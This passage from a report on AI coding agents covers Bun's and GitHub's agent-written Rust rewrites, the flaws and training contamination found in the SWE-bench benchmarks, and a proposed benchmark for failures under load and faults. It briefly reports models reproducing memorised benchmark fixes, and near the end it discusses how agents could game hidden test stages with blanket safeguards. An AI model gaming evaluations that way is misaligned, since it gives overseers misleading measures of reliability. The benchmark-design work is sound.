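- **Hot reloading:** A check in the code also did some necessary work. Rust removes such checks from release builds, so the work stopped there but continued in the builds that developers use.
- **Text with an odd number of bytes:** The Zig code ignored the last byte, while the Rust code crashed.
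- **File names:** An agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old code had 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272.
- **Colored text:** The Rust code processed color markers too late and printed a stray letter after some package names.

The limit on file names is the regression most relevant to system-level failure, because the code works until a project becomes large enough. Real projects reached the limit, but no test can have reached it, since every test passed. Sumner says little about how people found the other regressions.

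Sumner merged the port on May 14 but wasn't confident enough to release it. Continuous testing with generated inputs then ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. Claude Code began using the port on June 17, while the public release was still the Zig version. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the unreleased version number inside a copy of Claude Code. Sumner reported that startup on Linux became 10% faster and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed."

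That is good evidence against common, serious faults, but one product uses only part of Bun. A command-line tool, for example, would hardly use hot reloading for websites. The cloud company Prisma tested the port against specific failures it had already seen, including memory leaks and a connection pool that did not recover after a virtual machine paused, and the port handled them. Other users could install a preview and report problems before the general release.

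Nineteen regressions are few for a million-line change, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. But Sumner published the count on July 8, before the general release, so it can't include faults that appeared only once everyone had the port.

### GitHub's rebuild of the Copilot runtime

GitHub replaced its Copilot runtime piece by piece. The runtime handles the sessions, tools and model calls behind GitHub's coding agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes moving it from TypeScript to 800,000 lines of Rust, most of which agents wrote. The work took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in model fees.

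According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the old and new code ran together through an interface called N-API, and the team checked the port with automated tests and human review. Engineer's Codex reports that each of the 128 pull requests replaced one component and that GitHub shipped 135 releases during the port. That averages about one new component per release, so the team had few components to suspect if a release went wrong, although colleagues were adding features at the same time.

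The pull requests were still large, averaging about 6,250 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, to read the whole port carefully. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that nobody did this, so the port's safety depended heavily on the tests and the gradual release. The riskiest step, loading the Rust runtime into another program's process, was still opt-in in early October. Loaded this way, the runtime ran 6 to 21 times as fast as the old one in GitHub's benchmarks. Speed and cost don't show how many faults the port introduced, so GitHub's case is better evidence that a gradual rewrite is practical than that it is safer.

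GitHub's step-by-step approach seems better for a service that many people depend on, because each step is small enough to undo. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft also moved Copilot Cowork, another agent product, from Python to Rust while it was live. Replacing everything at once is more reasonable for a program like Bun, whose users can stay on the old version until they trust the new one.

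A stricter check is possible when a program always gives the same output for the same input. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used agents to port about 25,000 lines of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, required the two versions' output to match byte for byte, and found no regressions. Services whose results depend on timing rarely meet this condition.

Equivalence is also the wrong goal if the old program is faulty. Bun's port carried over an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and the lower limit on file names made that error possible to trigger. A perfect translation of the stock-reservation code into another language would pass every comparison with the original and keep all three defects.

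## What coding-agent benchmarks leave unmeasured

The stock-reservation change would probably get full marks on the best-known coding benchmarks. Their graders run tests on one machine, with no other traffic and every dependency working, and the change's three defects do no harm under those conditions. A high score is good evidence that an agent can fix bugs that a test suite can reproduce on demand, but weak evidence about how the agent's changes behave in production.

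### How SWE-bench grades a change

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, set the pattern for many later benchmarks. It contains resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the issue text and the code as it was before the fix. The research organization Epoch AI points out that a project maintainer would see the same information.

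The agent writes a change, and the grader applies it inside a container and runs two sets of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes them:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. They check that the change resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the original fix. They check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

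The agent doesn't see these tests, and it solves the task only if they all pass. For "reserve stock at checkout", the fail-to-pass tests might check that an order reduces the stock by one and that the shop refuses an order for a sold-out item, and the agent's code would pass both.

### Why timing bugs rarely qualify

The fail-to-pass rule tends to exclude bugs that depend on timing. Suppose a developer fixed a lost update and added a test that sends two orders at the same moment. The test fails in only 5% of runs on the old code, so a benchmark builder who runs it once has a 95% chance of seeing it pass and classifying it as pass-to-pass. If it was the only new test, the task then has no fail-to-pass test and is left out of the benchmark.

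A careful benchmark builder who requires a test to fail three times in a row will exclude even more intermittent bugs. A test for a bug that appears in 5% of runs has a one in 8,000 chance of qualifying, and even a test for a bug that appears in half of all runs has only a one in eight chance. A test that pauses one reservation between its read and its write fails every time, so it qualifies. A benchmark built this way will therefore contain few concurrency bugs except those that the original developer learned to reproduce on demand.

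Benchmark builders also have a good reason to remove unstable tests. If a task has 20 tests that each fail at random 1% of the time, the grader will reject 18% of correct changes.

There is some evidence that benchmark builders remove tasks with unreliable tests. OpenAI found that some of SWE-bench's tests "could spuriously fail" depending on the setup, such as the operating system or Python version. This was one of three flaws that OpenAI set out to remove in 2024, when it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems it dropped for each flaw, so the number of timing-related tasks among them is unknown. The fail-to-pass rule is the stronger reason to expect few timing-related tasks.

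### High scores on flawed tests

SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of coding agents, and the newest models now solve nearly all of its tasks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% by June 2026, according to figures R&D World (2026) compiled from model developers' own documents.

OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark in February. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the description, so correct solutions that don't use that name fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out.

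OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, which means they had seen those problems in training. Later scores fit this finding. About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed, so an agent that solved none of them would score at most 83.6%. To reach 95.5%, Mythos 5 must have passed at least roughly 60 of them. It may have inferred some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but an obvious alternative is that it remembered them from training. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, which fits the high scores better if "flawed" means unsolvable.

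OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

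Most of these flaws make scores too low, because the tests reject correct work. Low coverage, where the tests accept an incomplete change, matters more here. OpenAI's engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks (about 69), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30). These figures probably miss most system-level defects, because the reviewers checked whether the tests covered the requested feature, not how the feature behaves under load.

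The audits didn't regrade the agents with stronger tests, so they don't show how far scores would fall. The fall could be large, judging by the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests in *SpecBench*.

### What current benchmarks cover

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June, and OpenAI has named no successor. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode and the Artificial Analysis index, but for neither version of SWE-bench. The announcement doesn't explain how graders reach the scores, so readers can't tell from it whether any of the tasks involve heavy traffic or failing services.

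The designs of several other benchmarks are better known. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a task, such as configuring a server. GSO and SWE-Perf give it existing code to speed up. Earlier sections described *SpecBench* (large programs), *CONCUR* (concurrent Java) and *VIBEPASS* (fault-finding).

In this table, "no" means that the grader doesn't create the condition on purpose, although an individual task may still involve it:

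| Benchmark | Concurrency | Load | Injected faults | Several services | Realistic data size | Behavior over time | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Rarely | No | No | No | No | No | Tests from the original fix, and older tests |
| SWE-bench Pro | Rarely | No | No | No | No | No | Tests for the new feature, and older tests |
| Terminal-Bench | Some tasks | No | No | Some tasks | Some tasks | No | Tests of the machine's final state |
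| GSO | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Correct results at close to an expert's speed |
| SWE-Perf | No | No | No | No | No | No | Older tests still pass, and run faster |
| *SpecBench* | No | No | No | No | No | No | Hidden tests that combine features |
| *CONCUR* | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | A search of thread schedules |
| *VIBEPASS* | No | No | No | No | No | No | A test that fails only on the faulty program |

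The performance benchmarks come closest to measuring load, but they time one program doing a fixed job. An agent could speed up the shop by caching the stock count, and such a benchmark would score the change as an improvement even if two servers then sold the same unit from their separate caches. The retry defect involves no slow code. The shop's own part of each payment call might take microseconds, and the overload comes from the number of calls.

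*CONCUR* is the only one of the eight benchmarks that would reliably expose a lost update, because its grader controls the order in which the steps run. *SysMoBench* also deals with concurrency, but the model writes a specification instead of changing the code.

### Benchmarks of agents that repair running systems

Some benchmarks do create load and faults, but they test diagnosis and repair rather than writing code. Benchmarks for site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping live systems running, start with a system that is already failing. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 such problems on live applications made of many services, including a hotel booking site and a social network. The agent can read measurements and logs and run commands. It must submit a diagnosis and then repair the system.

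One problem reproduces a metastable failure. The benchmark sets a 50-millisecond timeout and a limit of 30 retries, sends the hotel site 3,000 requests per second, and briefly overloads its processors. If every request uses all 30 retries, the site's services receive up to 93,000 calls per second, including first attempts, and the overload continues after the processors recover.

The graders are more thorough than a test suite. Software judges the repair by checking the system's state and other signs, such as whether users' requests succeed again. A language model judges the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent found the original fault or only a service it affected. The agent needs seven favorable answers to pass. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

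Agents succeeded at 38.1% to 72.6% of diagnoses and 40.4% to 78.5% of repairs, depending on the agent and model. They did well on application faults but much worse on faults in other layers, such as the operating system or hardware, with differences of up to 40%. They also tended to stop after explaining part of a failure with several causes.

ITBench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, simulates failures in a live environment. Clark and colleagues consider it oversimplified because it mostly injects one application fault at a time into an otherwise quiet system. ITBench competes with their own benchmark, but the distinction matters for judging how an agent copes with a real incident, where unrelated errors appear in the same logs.

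A good *SREGym* score would be reassuring if the shop wanted an agent to handle its outages. It doesn't show whether the same agent would write a retry loop that causes one. (OpenAI's announcement also has results for SRE-Bench, which sounds similar but tests whether models can reverse engineer compiled programs.)

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects faults into the tools that an agent itself uses. Agents booked travel, scheduled meetings, handled support tickets and placed orders while some of their tool calls timed out or returned incomplete data. The simpler of the two agent designs tested recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and the more complex one from 35 of 52. The models used, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are far behind current ones.

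An agent could cause something close to the shop's double charge by placing an order, getting a timeout and placing the order again. But the published algorithm returns the timeout without carrying out the tool call, so it simulates only a lost request, where retrying is harmless. It doesn't simulate a lost reply, where the first order went through and retrying duplicates it.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

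In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared SWE-bench results with the judgments of project maintainers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and decided whether to merge each one without knowing who had written it.

People disagree about whether to accept a change, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automated grader's on average, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers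 would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

The reasons ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or did not resolve the issue. The last two are more worrying because those changes had also passed the tests. Newer models had fewer serious problems. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's objections, so the comparison was harder on them than real work in that respect. It was more lenient in others, because the maintainers ignored missing tests and METR had deleted leftover debugging files. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra such instructions for FrontierCode, telling it to follow the project's conventions and produce "clean, mergeable code".

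The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year older than Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The gap may therefore be smaller now. METR found weak evidence that the gap had been growing by about 10 points a year. When the analysis included only models that led the field at release, the estimate fell to about 4 points a year and was not statistically significant.

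Maintainers' approval is a higher standard than a passing test suite, but it doesn't measure system-level failure. The maintainers read the changes without running the projects' tests or putting the software under load. The human fixes in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, in software that mostly runs as a single program on a developer's machine. A maintainer might notice a missing idempotency key in the stock-reservation change, but could hardly calculate from the diff that above 333 orders per second, the shop can't recover from a two-second pause.

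### The case for simple scores

An advantage of SWE-bench and its successors over more realistic tests is that anyone can run the same 500 tasks on two models at modest cost and compare the results. A developer can also repeat the run after every change to an agent. METR stresses that its findings don't make benchmarks useless for comparing models. In its data, maintainers also accepted more changes from newer models, so the automated scores correctly showed the direction of progress.

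A second argument is that general skill carries over. An agent that understands large codebases and fixes difficult bugs may also be better at anticipating a lost reply, even if no benchmark tests for that. Jarmak treats transfer from a public single-repository benchmark to a large organization's systems as an assumption to test.

OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra and three other models allow a rough test. They include a set of internal database migration tasks. Migrations are closer to system-level work than most bug fixes, because a mistake can damage existing data or break other code that uses it:

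| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Database migrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% | 63.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% | 57.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% | 42.7% |

Terminal-Bench ranks the four models in the same order as the migration tasks. DeepSWE hardly predicts that order, since it puts Fable 5.1 last and GPT-5.6 Sol second. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, nearly matching GPT-6 Astra, but only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench.

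Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, and two rankings of four would match by chance one time in 24. OpenAI also designed the migration tasks and doesn't describe how it graded them. Still, the results suggest that some skill carries over and that how much depends on the benchmark. Similarly, in *SREGym*, agents that were good at application faults were much weaker elsewhere. So a team can reasonably use public scores to choose which agents to try, but it needs its own tests to decide which of the agents' changes to release.

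### A benchmark for system-level failures

A better benchmark could reuse the tests that exposed the defects in the stock-reservation change. Each task would be a small working system, for example a shop with an order service, a database and a payment service, together with a request for a change. The agent could run and test the system as much as it liked. The grader would then put the finished change through these hidden stages:

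1. Run ordinary tests of the requested feature and of everything that worked before.
2. Send overlapping requests for the same record, controlling their order where possible.
3. Drop replies, delay them, and kill processes between related writes.
4. Raise the load, pause a service for a few seconds, return to normal traffic and measure the recovery.

After each stage, the grader would check invariants, such as at most one charge per order. *SREGym* already provides parts of this setup. It can increase traffic, inject 47 kinds of fault and deploy an application with a known bug. A benchmark builder could deploy the agent's change in place of the known bug.

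OpenAI's audits show how unfair a hidden test can be when it checks for something nobody requested. A benchmark builder could therefore write two versions of each request. The first would read only "reserve stock at checkout". The second would add that the shop must never oversell, must never charge twice, and must recover within a minute from a short pause at 700 orders per second. An agent that fails only with the first version can write the safe code but doesn't guard against these failures unless told to, while an agent that fails with both lacks the skill to write it.

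The benchmark's grader also needs testing. For each task, engineers would write several correct solutions and several with known defects. The grader is too strict if it rejects a correct solution and too weak if it accepts a defective one. Jarmak illustrates why planting defects is better than waiting for them to occur. If only two of 100 sampled changes are defective, missing one cuts the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. With 40 planted defects, each miss lowers the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

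**Repeated runs.** The grader should run the second and third stages many times. A defect that shows up in 20% of runs has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 14 runs. Variation between runs does no harm here, though it would lead builders of ordinary benchmarks to discard the task. Correct code never charges a customer twice, so a single double charge is enough to fail the change. This is fair only if the correct solutions pass every run. Response times vary even in correct code, so the grader would have to average them over several runs.

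The agent should also attempt each task several times, because a single attempt can't show how consistently it writes safe code. An agent that writes safe code in 80% of independent attempts has only a 33% chance of doing so five times in a row.

The most useful score would be the number of failures per accepted change. A change counts as accepted if it passes the first stage and a reviewer who doesn't know who wrote it would merge it. Each distinct way it fails in the hidden stages counts as one failure, so the stock-reservation change would count as one accepted change with three failures.

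Suppose out of 100 tasks, agent A gets 90 changes accepted with 36 failures, while agent B gets 70 accepted with 7 failures. An ordinary benchmark would rank A first. But A has 0.4 failures per accepted change and B has 0.1, so a team that runs a payment system might well prefer B. A benchmark should report both the number of accepted changes and the failures per accepted change, because an agent could reach zero failures by attempting only trivial changes.

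Finally, researchers would have to check whether the benchmark score predicts failures in real projects. One way is to count later fixes to merged changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did this with a language model that agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. If agents with few failures in the benchmark also produced changes that needed few such fixes in real projects, the score would deserve some trust. This check covers only failures that somebody noticed and repaired.

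### What it would cost, and how agents could beat it

Running the benchmark would be affordable. If it had 100 tasks with five attempts each, and the hidden stages took 90 minutes on ten machines per attempt, it would use 7,500 machine-hours. At 20 cents per machine-hour, that would cost $1,500, plus the agent's fees.

Building a benchmark for system-level failures would take far more work, because every task needs a working system, several correct solutions, planted defects and people to check them all. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 flagged tasks, so finding the flaws in an existing benchmark took 1,430 reviews. Combining ready-made parts offers limited help. *SREGym*'s faults and services allow 3,623 workable combinations, but its builders have validated only 90 problems from start to finish.

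A small benchmark would also be imprecise. Telling apart two agents whose accepted changes fail at rates of 10% and 15% requires about 680 accepted changes from each, by the same formula as for canary releases. Comparing the agents task by task reduces this number, because some tasks are harder than others for both agents.

Agents could learn to pass the hidden stages without becoming more careful. If every task contains a retry, a model trained on similar tasks will add idempotency keys everywhere. It might lock whole tables to avoid lost updates, or refuse most orders as soon as traffic rises. The benchmark can penalize these habits by including tasks where they do harm, such as one where a customer deliberately places two identical orders, or one where a long lock would slow sales of a popular item. It should also include plain tasks, like rewording a message, where any added safeguards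 count against the agent.

The builders would need to vary the length of the pause, the traffic and the choice of faults between runs, and keep some of the tasks private. Otherwise the solutions could end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. But outsiders can't audit private tasks for the kinds of flaws that OpenAI found in public ones. The builders could release each set of tasks after retiring it, so that others can check past scores.
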